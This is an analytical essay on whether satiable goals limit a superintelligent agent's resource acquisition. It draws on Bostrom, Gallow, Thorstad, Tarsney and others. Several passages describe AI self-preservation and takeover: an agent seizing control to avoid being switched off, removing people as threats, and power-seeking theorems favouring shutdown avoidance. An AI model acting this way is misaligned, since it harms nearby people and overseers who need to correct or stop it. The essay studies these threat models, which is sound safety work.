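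Even a tiny discount would make the long sleep unattractive. On the standard cosmological model, distances between galaxies will eventually double every 12 billion years, and the energy needed to erase a bit will halve at the same pace. Waiting would therefore be worthwhile only if the discount rate was below about one in 17 billion a year. An agent that discounted by experienced time rather than calendar time could avoid this limit by pausing its minds until the universe was cold.

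Bennett, Hanson and Riedel (2019), in *Comment on 'The aestivation hypothesis for resolving Fermi's paradox'*, argue that even a perfectly patient agent has no reason to wait yet. Erasing a bit means moving disorder, or entropy, out of the computer. The aestivation hypothesis assumes that this entropy must go into the background radiation, so the radiation's temperature matters. But the universe is full of objects at different temperatures, and an agent could run a heat engine between a hot one and a cold one to power the erasure and move the entropy into the cold one.

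Erasing a bit then uses up the same amount of order whatever the temperature of space, so the agent gains nothing by waiting to do it. Bennett and colleagues conclude that waiting helps only after the agent has taken control of all accessible matter and used up the temperature differences within it. Their argument applies to any activity limited by usable energy, including moving stars to make a work of art. They warn that their simple model leaves out features of the real background radiation that could undermine both sides' conclusions.

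The two papers disagree about when to use resources, but neither gives a patient agent a reason to leave them uncollected. Bennett and colleagues think the cooling of space gives the agent an extra reason to seize matter, even matter that is all at one temperature and seems useless. The agent could use it to build containers that trap background radiation. As the radiation outside cooled, new containers would hold colder radiation than the agent's existing stores, and the agent could run an engine on the temperature difference.

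## Why a modest goal may still call for large reserves

An agent may also want matter for protection, even if it has no direct use for it. A person-affecting agent that could satisfy everyone alive with a hundred stars might take all the others to keep those hundred safe. Satiable and insatiable goals would then lead to the same expansion, which would undermine the whole comparison of views.

### The argument for unlimited reserves

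Bostrom argued in 2012 that this could happen with almost any goal. His argument has four premises:

1. An agent can never be completely certain that it has met its goal, or that its success will last.
2. More resources can always reduce the remaining doubt, by paying for backups, defences, further checks and computers that search for better plans.
3. Once probes can copy themselves, further resources cost less and less.
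4. An agent that maximises expected value accepts any gain that exceeds its cost, however small.

Bostrom's example is an agent whose only goal is to make 32 paperclips. Once it has made them, it can test whether they meet the specification, and then test again in case it made a mistake. Each test adds much less expected value than the one before, but the agent keeps testing, and acquiring resources for more tests, as long as no other action has a higher expected value.

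In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom applied the argument to an AI that wants only to calculate the digits of pi. It would have reason to remove people because they might threaten it and because it could use the matter they are made of. In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow quotes the book's conclusion that catastrophe is the default outcome of creating superintelligence, but notes that Bostrom hedged most of his claims. Pi has endless digits, so calculating them is an insatiable goal, and the paperclip example is a better test of whether the argument applies to satiable goals.

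Discounting doesn't necessarily stop the process. Bostrom considers whether an agent that discounts the future would plan to send one more probe in 100 million years. Discounting reduces the present value of both what the probe would collect and the resources needed to send it, so the agent would still send it. This reasoning works for journeys between neighbouring stars, which take years, but it can fail for journeys to other galaxies, where the agent spends the resources millions of years before it benefits.

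### A goal with a small chance of failure

Suppose that meeting a goal is worth 1 and failing is worth 0, and that an agent with *R* units of resources fails with probability *k*/*R*. The expected value is 1 − *k*/*R*. One more unit adds *k*/*R* − *k*/(*R* + 1), which is about *k*/*R*² when *R* is large. The table measures resources in stars and sets *k* at one in a million.

| Stars held | Chance of failure | Gain from one more star |
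|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10⁻⁶ | 5 × 10⁻⁷ |
| 1,000 | 10⁻⁹ | 10⁻¹² |
| 10¹¹ (Milky Way) | 10⁻¹⁷ | 10⁻²⁸ |
| 2 × 10²¹ (accessible universe) | 5 × 10⁻²⁸ | 2.5 × 10⁻⁴⁹ |

The gain never reaches zero, so the agent never has strictly enough. But if acquiring each new star also causes a fixed expected loss *c*, the agent stops at about √(*k*/*c*) stars. For example, if acquiring a star carries a one in a trillion chance of ruining the goal, the agent stops at 1,000 stars. If that chance is a hundred times smaller, it stops at only 10,000. The agent would expand beyond the Milky Way only if the loss per star were below 10⁻²⁸. A total-view agent gains the same amount of welfare from every star, so a fixed welfare loss too small to deter it from acquiring the first star won't deter it from acquiring later ones.

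Self-copying probes make this reply weaker. Most of their downside comes before the first launch, so the agent weighs it once against the gain from all the stars together. If the agent has one star, acquiring the rest of the accessible universe would reduce its chance of failure by almost one in a million, so it would launch if the risk to its goal were smaller than that. If it already had the Milky Way, the risk would have to be below one in 10¹⁷.

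A launch probably couldn't be that safe, because copying errors could accumulate in the probes and distant settlements could turn against the agent that founded them. Bostrom himself says that a dominant agent might not develop a technology that could threaten the agent's stability.

These results depend on how quickly extra resources reduce the chance of failure. If each backup has an independent 10 per cent chance of failing, ten backups all fail only once in 10 billion cases, so the agent soon has little use for more. If the backups share a flaw, such as a misunderstanding of the goal, more copies won't protect against it.

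The chance of failure could also fall much more slowly, for instance in inverse proportion to the tenth root of resources. An agent with a 1 per cent chance of failure with one star would still have a 0.08 per cent chance with the Milky Way and a 0.007 per cent chance with the accessible universe. That agent would have far more reason to expand. So might an agent whose defences had to keep pace with a rival civilisation's.

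### Gambles, conflicts and bargains

Even if both agents would take free stars, they would act very differently if they had to risk the stars they already had to get more. With one star and *k* at one in a million, the agent with the satiable goal would stake its star to win a second only if its chance of winning were above 99.99995 per cent, whereas a total-view agent would do so at any chance above 50 per cent.

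Suppose other people control the rest of the Milky Way, and attacking them would carry a one in 1,000 chance of destroying the satiable agent's project. Victory could improve that agent's chance of success by at most one in a million, so it would not attack. A total-view agent with one star might attack with only a one in a billion chance of winning, if it saw little value in how the others were using the galaxy, because it would gain about 100 stars on average.

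Neighbours could also win the satiable agent's cooperation by giving it very few resources. A second star would halve its chance of failure, and so provide half of everything it could gain from the universe. Another 98 stars would bring this to 99 per cent. Neighbours would have to give a total-view agent 99 per cent of the accessible universe to provide the same share of its possible gain.

However, a satiable goal doesn't make an agent safe while its prospects are poor. Suppose an agent has a 90 per cent chance of success because people might switch it off. Seizing control would raise this to 99 per cent, but the attempt has a 5 per cent chance of ending in complete failure. Trying to seize control therefore gives the agent about a 94 per cent chance of success overall, so it makes the attempt. People near a newly built AI would be at risk even if it had no interest in distant galaxies.

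### Goals that are never finished

An agent that wants a fixed number of paperclips is almost done once it has made and counted them, but an agent that wants people to be well off has to keep them that way year after year. The second agent may always want more resources, even if a modest amount would keep everyone well off in any given year. Suppose that, with one star, there is a one in a million chance each year of a disaster that kills everyone the agent serves, and that doubling its resources halves this risk. The expected time before a disaster is then a million years with one star and two million with two.

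If every happy year counts equally, doubling the resources doubles the attainable value, even if there is a low limit on how good any single year can be. A person-affecting agent would then want the whole accessible universe to protect a few billion people, and would need much of it to fuel their very long lives.

A ceiling on the value of a whole life would prevent this. If the ceiling exists because a person's links to their earlier self fade by 1 per cent a year, one star would be enough to secure 99.99 per cent of the value of an endless happy life, even with the yearly risk of one in a million.

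### Settling for good enough

A designer could try to prevent endless acquisition by making the agent satisfice, or accept any option that meets a set standard instead of looking for the best one. For example, the agent could stop improving a plan once its chance of failure was below one in a million. It would then have no reason to continue, but it would still be allowed to. A plan that filled the universe with defences would also meet the standard, and the agent might choose it because it found that plan first. The agent might also hand the task to another system that maximises.

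The standard itself can require large reserves. In the example, reducing the chance of failure to one in a trillion takes a million stars. If the agent must also be certain that it has met the standard, it can keep spending resources checking its own estimate.

A small penalty for each star, built into the objective, works better because it gives the agent a reason to stop. A penalty of one trillionth of the goal's value per star would make the satiable agent stop at 1,000 stars. For a total-view agent, a fixed penalty makes no difference unless it exceeds the value a star can produce, in which case the agent has no reason to expand at all. The designer would also have to define what counts as holding a star, or the agent could avoid the penalty by letting independent probes hold stars on its behalf.

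### Whether useful resources are worth pursuing

Recent critics of instrumental convergence question whether an agent will pursue resources just because they would be useful. Gallow says that being a billionaire might help him achieve his aims, but that he is unlikely to try to become one because it would take too much time and he might fail. Similarly, an agent that only wants to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible has no reason to gather resources first, because that would delay the delivery.

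A common reply is that a superintelligent agent would give up very little by acquiring resources. Gallow objects that we can't assume this without knowing what the agent wants. If it has a welfare objective, we know some of what it would lose. For the person-affecting agent, each day of delay loses about two parts in 100,000 of the attainable value, because people die. If building defences first delayed help by just one day, the loss would be 20 times the one-in-a-million gain in safety that the whole universe could provide. The agent could avoid this loss by building defences while it helped people.

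Gallow also considers an agent whose desires are chosen at random. Such an agent is equally likely to prefer either of two options with independent consequences. He finds no general bias towards acquiring resources, but he does find one towards options that leave less to chance. That bias does not clearly favour building reserves, because launching probes into unknown space could leave more to chance than staying at home. His results are most useful for predicting what an AI will do when nobody knows its goals. If we know that an agent wants to protect 8.2 billion people, we can calculate what another star is worth to it.

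Sharadin, in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, asks what it means for an action to promote a goal. One answer is that the action makes success more likely than if the agent hadn't taken it. But suppose a job applicant will certainly succeed if he writes to either the head of department or the dean, and would write to the dean if he didn't write to the head. By this definition, writing to the head doesn't promote his goal, although it guarantees him the job.

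Sharadin's solution is to compare each action with a specific alternative. Writing to the head promotes the applicant's goal compared with writing to the college president, who would turn him down, but not compared with writing to the dean. Similarly, taking a galaxy may promote a satiable goal compared with doing nothing, but not compared with taking a hundred stars and stopping, if the larger expansion adds more risk than it removes. Sharadin also thinks any reasons to acquire extreme amounts of resources are probably very weak. This matches the tiny gains in the example, but a maximiser will act on even a weak reason if it has no reason not to.

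Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, adds that even if agents pursue power, they might not pursue enough of it to cause a catastrophe. Money would help him achieve many of his goals, he says, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. He argues that theorems about power-seeking don't show that agents would seek that much power. One such theorem, by Alexander Turner and colleagues, shows that most ways of assigning rewards to possible states favour keeping options open, and therefore avoiding shutdown.

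Thorstad imagines replacing shutdown with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that an agent can never leave. By the same theorem, most agents would tend to go there. If they would, Dreamland is an easy way to make them safe. But if they wouldn't, because its states are all much alike, then the number of options is a poor guide to behaviour. Similarly, a satiable agent might have billions of uses for another galaxy and gain almost nothing from any of them.

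Bostrom also argues that an agent has reason to build defences to stop anyone from changing its goal. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* (Southan, Ward and Semler, 2025) argues that instrumental rationality doesn't require an agent to preserve its goals. If that is right, this reason for defences is weaker, but the agent would still have to defend the people it serves.

In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) defends part of Bostrom's claim. He defines power as the ability to bring about a wider range of probabilities over outcomes. If a new position lets an agent shift the probabilities further in every direction, an agent with almost any goal will prefer it and will accept at least a small risk to reach it. Gaining all-purpose resources such as energy might put an agent in such a position, but real choices usually close off some possibilities while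 opening others.

The kind of power an agent wants depends on its goal. Suppose there are ten equally likely outcomes, and the agent can either rule out one of them or make one three times as likely as each of the others. An "easy to please" agent, for which nine outcomes are perfect and one is worthless, will rule out the worthless one and be certain of success. Boosting a perfect outcome would give it only a 92 per cent chance. A "hard to please" agent, for which only one outcome has any value, will boost that one, because this gives it a 25 per cent chance of success, while ruling out a worthless outcome would give it only 11 per cent.

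An agent with a satiable goal and enough resources to meet it is easy to please, and wants power mainly to guard against the worst cases. A total-view agent is hard to please if nearly every future falls far short of the best. Tarsney concludes that near-absolute power would tempt most agents unless their prospects without it were already very good or seeking it had serious downsides. A few stars can be enough to give an agent with a satiable goal very good prospects, but a total-view agent needs most of the accessible universe.

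### When expansion is free

Bostrom's argument still holds if taking more stars involves no sacrifice, no risk and no loss of the agent's ability to do anything else it values. An agent with a satiable goal would then take them all. But the agent's objective determines what counts as a sacrifice. A presentist agent gives no weight to the people who might otherwise have lived in a distant galaxy, so it could use the galaxy's resources to recheck work it had already checked a trillion times. On the total view, this would waste nearly all the value those resources could have produced.

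The agent would give up the galaxy for a tiny improvement in the lives of the people it serves, so a small penalty in its objective for taking resources could prevent the waste. But the penalty would have to be included from the start, because the agent might be unable to recall its probes after launch.

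## Goals that combine several views

Many people would hesitate to commit to only one of these views. Someone might care most about the people alive today, but also think it would be somewhat good to fill other galaxies with happy lives. An agent with this mixture will usually want as much of the universe as a total-view agent does, even if it gives the total view little weight. But satiable views need so few resources that dividing the universe can come close to satisfying several views at once.

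### The least satiable part takes over

Suppose an agent gives a weight of *a* to the total view and 1 − *a* to the person-affecting view. It uses *x* of its stars for the 8.2 billion people alive today and *y* for new lives. Its score is

*a* × *y*/*T* + (1 − *a*) × (1 − 0.82/*x*),

where *T* is the number of stars in the accessible universe, 2 × 10²¹. The part of the formula for existing people assumes a ceiling on how good a life can be, as in the earlier example where a hundred stars gave them 99 per cent of the maximum. Before weighting, each view scores about 1 if it gets the whole universe.

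Each extra star for new lives adds *a*/*T* to the score. Each extra star for existing people adds about (1 − *a*) × 0.82/*x*², which starts out far larger but shrinks quickly. The agent should therefore give existing people every star until the two amounts are equal, at *x* = √(0.82*T*(1 − *a*)/*a*), and use the rest for new lives.

| Weight on the total view | Stars for existing people | Share of the universe for new lives |
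|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4 × 10¹⁰ (two fifths of the Milky Way) | All but one part in 50 billion |
| 1% | 4 × 10¹¹ (four galaxies) | All but one part in 5 billion |
| One in a million | 4 × 10¹³ (400 galaxies) | All but one part in 50 million |
| One in a trillion | 4 × 10¹⁶ (400,000 galaxies) | All but one part in 50,000 |

The weights affect the agent's attitude to risk and delay more than how far it expands. If the total view has a weight of 1 per cent, the agent would still expand as far as a total-view agent. But the Milky Way alone provides 99 per cent of the attainable value, so the agent wouldn't risk much to get the rest. It would also be in as much of a hurry as a person-affecting agent, because existing people are dying and each year of delay would lose about 0.75 per cent of the attainable value.

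The total view takes over so completely only because the ceiling makes existing people easy to satisfy. If their welfare instead rises with the logarithm of resources, they can keep benefiting from new galaxies. They would get 18 per cent of the universe if the total view had a weight of 10 per cent. If its weight were below about 2 per cent, the agent would still take every galaxy but use them all to enrich the same 8.2 billion people.

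*Beyond Existential Risk* (2026) discusses an argument that most people have mixed goals like this. Returns diminish rapidly when people spend on themselves but are much steadier when they spend on moral causes, so a rich enough person with even a weak wish to do good would spend almost everything on moral causes. But insatiable wants don't have to be moral. Some people might want to live as long as possible or to collect galaxies. A want that is satiable for one person can also be insatiable for a group. Someone who wants to be the richest person alive will be content once they are, but if many people want this, no amount of wealth can satisfy them all.

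So far, the rich have not shifted most of their spending to moral causes. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise*, an essay from 2025, estimates that billionaires give away about $50 billion a year, around 6 per cent of what their wealth would earn at a 5 per cent return. This is weak evidence about how people would act if they owned galaxies, since no one today is close to that rich. But it suggests that an AI that copied people's desires might use most of the universe for whichever desire was hardest to satisfy, even if few people thought it the most important.

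### Uncertainty about which view is right

An agent that is unsure which view is correct can end up with the same formula. One common proposal is to score each outcome under every view, multiply each score by the probability that that view is right, and add the results. The weight *a* is then the probability that the total view is right.

To do this, the agent must put the views' scores on a common scale, which the views don't provide. The table above assumes that the same amount is at stake on both views in the accessible universe. The agent could instead assume that improving an existing person's life by a given amount has the same value on both views. Far more is then at stake on the total view, because it also counts all the new lives. Under this assumption, if the total view has a 1 per cent chance of being right, existing people get 16 stars instead of four galaxies, and the Milky Way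 provides one 20-billionth of the attainable value instead of 99 per cent.

Moorhouse and MacAskill show how the choice of scale can reverse a decision. They consider three utilitarian views, each with a one in three chance of being right. One puts no limit on value, one limits both how good and how bad the world can be, and one limits only how good it can be. The agent has two options:

- The safe option has a 90 per cent chance of the common-sense utopia, a 5 per cent chance of the best feasible future and a 5 per cent chance of extinction.
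- The ambitious option has a 70 per cent chance of the best feasible future, a 20 per cent chance of extinction and a 10 per cent chance of a terrible future.

Suppose all three views agree on how much better the best feasible future is than extinction. If the terrible future is the worst one possible, the safe option scores about 0.53. The ambitious option scores about −333 because one view counts the terrible future as 10,000 times as bad as the best feasible future is good. If the agent instead gives each view's scores the same variance across possible outcomes, the safe option is only slightly better than the ambitious one.

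A third method compares the views in pairs. Suffering seems equally bad on the unlimited view and on the view that limits only good outcomes, and happiness seems equally good on the two limited views. Linking these comparisons makes the stakes highest on the unlimited view, and the ambitious option wins by a wide margin.

Around the 1920s, astronomers began to realise that the universe was over a billion times larger than they had thought. If the scale is tied to the best feasible future, this discovery would have reduced the unlimited view's influence over choices of a known size by the same factor. Moorhouse and MacAskill find this absurd, and the same objection applies to the scale in the table above.

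They conclude that the unlimited view should probably count for more than the limited ones in choices between good futures. But they mention a possible reply, which is that by the unlimited view's own standard, its influence might be better used in worlds with vastly more resources than ours, leaving it with little weight in this one.

Philosophers disagree about which method is right, and *Beyond Existential Risk* notes that they also disagree about whether such comparisons are meaningful. The essay also warns that some methods lead back to fanaticism. If a view can outweigh a more likely one because it has a thousand times as much at stake, a still less likely view with a million times as much at stake can outweigh both, and so on.

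An agent could avoid comparing scales by imagining that the views negotiate. In 2009, Bostrom suggested a moral parliament, in which each view has delegates in proportion to its probability of being right. The Nash bargaining solution, a standard formula in economics, gives a rough idea of what the delegates might agree on. It maximises the product of the views' gains, with each gain raised to the power of that view's weight, so multiplying one view's scores by a million doesn't change the result.

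In the example with the ceiling, suppose the total view has 1 per cent of the delegates and neither side gets anything if they don't agree. Existing people again get about four galaxies, and the total view gets the rest. The parliament avoids the problem of scales, but the agent still expands almost everywhere.

### One galaxy for humans

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom considers an AI that tries to do whatever is objectively right and concludes that it should maximise pleasure. It might convert the accessible universe into hedonium, matter arranged to produce pleasure as efficiently as possible, and kill everyone in the process. Häggström's *Superintelligence odds and ends II* (2014) quotes Bostrom's suggested compromise of letting the AI have everything except the Milky Way, where humans and animals could flourish for billions of years and perhaps develop into something greater.

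Bostrom wrote that this would leave a hundred billion galaxies for pleasure. With the model's 20 billion, each view would give up the following share of the value it could attain with the whole universe:

| View | Share given up |
|---|---|
| Total | One part in 20 billion |
| Person-affecting, with a ceiling on welfare | One part in 120 billion |
| Person-affecting, with logarithmic welfare | 48% |
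| Average, with logarithmic welfare | 99% |

Increasing the reserve to 1 per cent of all galaxies would raise the value achieved under the person-affecting view with logarithmic welfare to 91 per cent of what is attainable. The value achieved under the total view would still be 99 per cent of what is attainable.

The average view does badly because the minds in the other galaxies count towards the average. In the model, a total-view agent would fill those galaxies with lives at a welfare of 1. The overall average would then be close to 1 however well people lived in the Milky Way. A single mind with the whole universe would have a welfare of 72. A reserve can satisfy a view only if, on that view, what happens outside the reserve doesn't make the outcome worse. On an asymmetric person-affecting view, for instance, any bad lives elsewhere would make it worse.

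Häggström doubts that Bostrom's preference for the reserve is compatible with giving morality great weight. He thinks the pleasure elsewhere is irrelevant because the choice affects only the Milky Way. Keeping the reserve might mean that 10²⁴ beings thrive there instead of 10⁴⁵ even happier ones. He compares Bostrom's appeal to fractions with justifying a murder by saying that more than 7 billion other people are still alive. He still shares Bostrom's intuitive preference for the reserve.

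The objection is sound on the total view. An agent certain of that view, and certain to get its way, would have no reason to spare the Milky Way. But the Milky Way is such a small fraction of the total that the agent should accept the compromise if refusing it carried more than a one in 20 billion chance of ending up with nothing.

Shulman and Bostrom suggest a similar split, with 99.99 per cent of resources going to super-beneficiaries and 0.01 per cent to humans. They estimate that this might be at least 90 per cent as good for humans as having all the resources. The model with logarithmic welfare gives 81 per cent.

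They think such an arrangement would be harder to maintain than to design, because digital minds could come to outnumber and outpace humans. One solution would be to make sure that most of those minds wanted to uphold the agreement, but that raises the question of whether engineering someone's consent is acceptable.

### A small share for modest values

In *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2020) extend this idea to any value that a tiny fraction of future resources could satisfy and that people oppose mainly because of its cost. They call the policy epsilon-magnanimity, after the symbol mathematicians use for a very small quantity. For example, if the world economy grew to 50–75 times its 2017 size, 5 per cent of it could give everyone an income of $40,000 a year.

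Bostrom and colleagues also imagine a planner who cares mostly about what consumers want and only slightly about animals. In a poor society, the planner might allow factory farming because it makes meat cheaper. In a sufficiently rich one, any concern for animals, however small, would lead the planner to discourage it. They conclude that in a very rich world, increasing the expected amount of altruism matters less than making sure that it isn't zero.

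If both views have the same amount at stake in the universe, the formula gives existing people 40 million stars and almost all the welfare they could have, even with a weight of only one in a million on the person-affecting view. But if the views are scaled to agree on the value of improving an existing person's life, the same weight gives these people fewer than two stars and about half of their possible welfare. A small weight protects existing people only on some scales, so guaranteeing them a share of resources would be safer.

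Bostrom and colleagues give three reasons for such a guarantee. Many people have modest values they want satisfied, the guarantee is a precaution against moral error that takes few resources, and people may have a duty to be generous. The guarantee could come about because many groups share influence over the future, or because one very powerful actor happens to be generous.

### When bargains fail

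Groups with different moral views could also reach these compromises by trading. Ord's *Moral Trade* defines moral trade as an exchange that leaves each side thinking that the world is better or that they have met their obligations more fully. In Forethought's example, a majority wants a common-sense utopia and a minority holds the total view. If the majority takes the Milky Way and the minority takes all the other galaxies, both get almost everything they want. Groups could also trade over time, since a person-affecting group wants nearby stars soon and a total-view group can wait for distant galaxies.

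*Paretotopian Goal Alignment* argues that the prospect of enormous growth makes people less inclined to fight over shares. Suppose two parties each have half of the world's resources, which are about to grow a thousandfold, and each party's welfare is the logarithm of its resources. A party that keeps its half gains 6.9 units of welfare, and one that seizes 90 per cent gains 7.5. If a failed attempt would forfeit the whole gain, trying to seize more is worthwhile only when the chance of success is at least 92 per cent. For a party whose value rises in proportion to resources, 90 per cent is worth 1.8 times as much as half with or without growth, so growth doesn't make it less willing to fight. The essay acknowledges that some people also want status or power over others, which growth does less to satisfy.

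Forethought therefore expects little from bargains between two linear views that don't discount the future. Groups with such views might agree on something they both value, such as minds that are blissful and wise. But if each view has a very specific idea of the best use of matter, a compromise will achieve little more than dividing the galaxies would. Similar views can be especially hard to reconcile. Two groups that value the worship of different gods may have less to offer each other than either has to offer an environmentalist group.

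Bargaining also creates opportunities for extortion. A group that doesn't care about animals could threaten to mistreat vast numbers of them unless another group hands over some of its galaxies. On views that give suffering more weight than happiness, the harm could outweigh most of the gains from trade even if groups rarely carry out such threats. People with better values may also be less willing to make threats, and so lose resources to people who make them.

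A view also gets nothing if nobody with power holds it, which is more likely when few people have power. A majority could ban something that a minority values greatly, even if the majority would lose almost nothing by allowing it.

The timing of negotiations also matters. People who bargained today might be nearly satisfied with long, comfortable lives and let others have the distant galaxies. If they waited until they already had such lives, they would be bargaining mainly over their insatiable wants.
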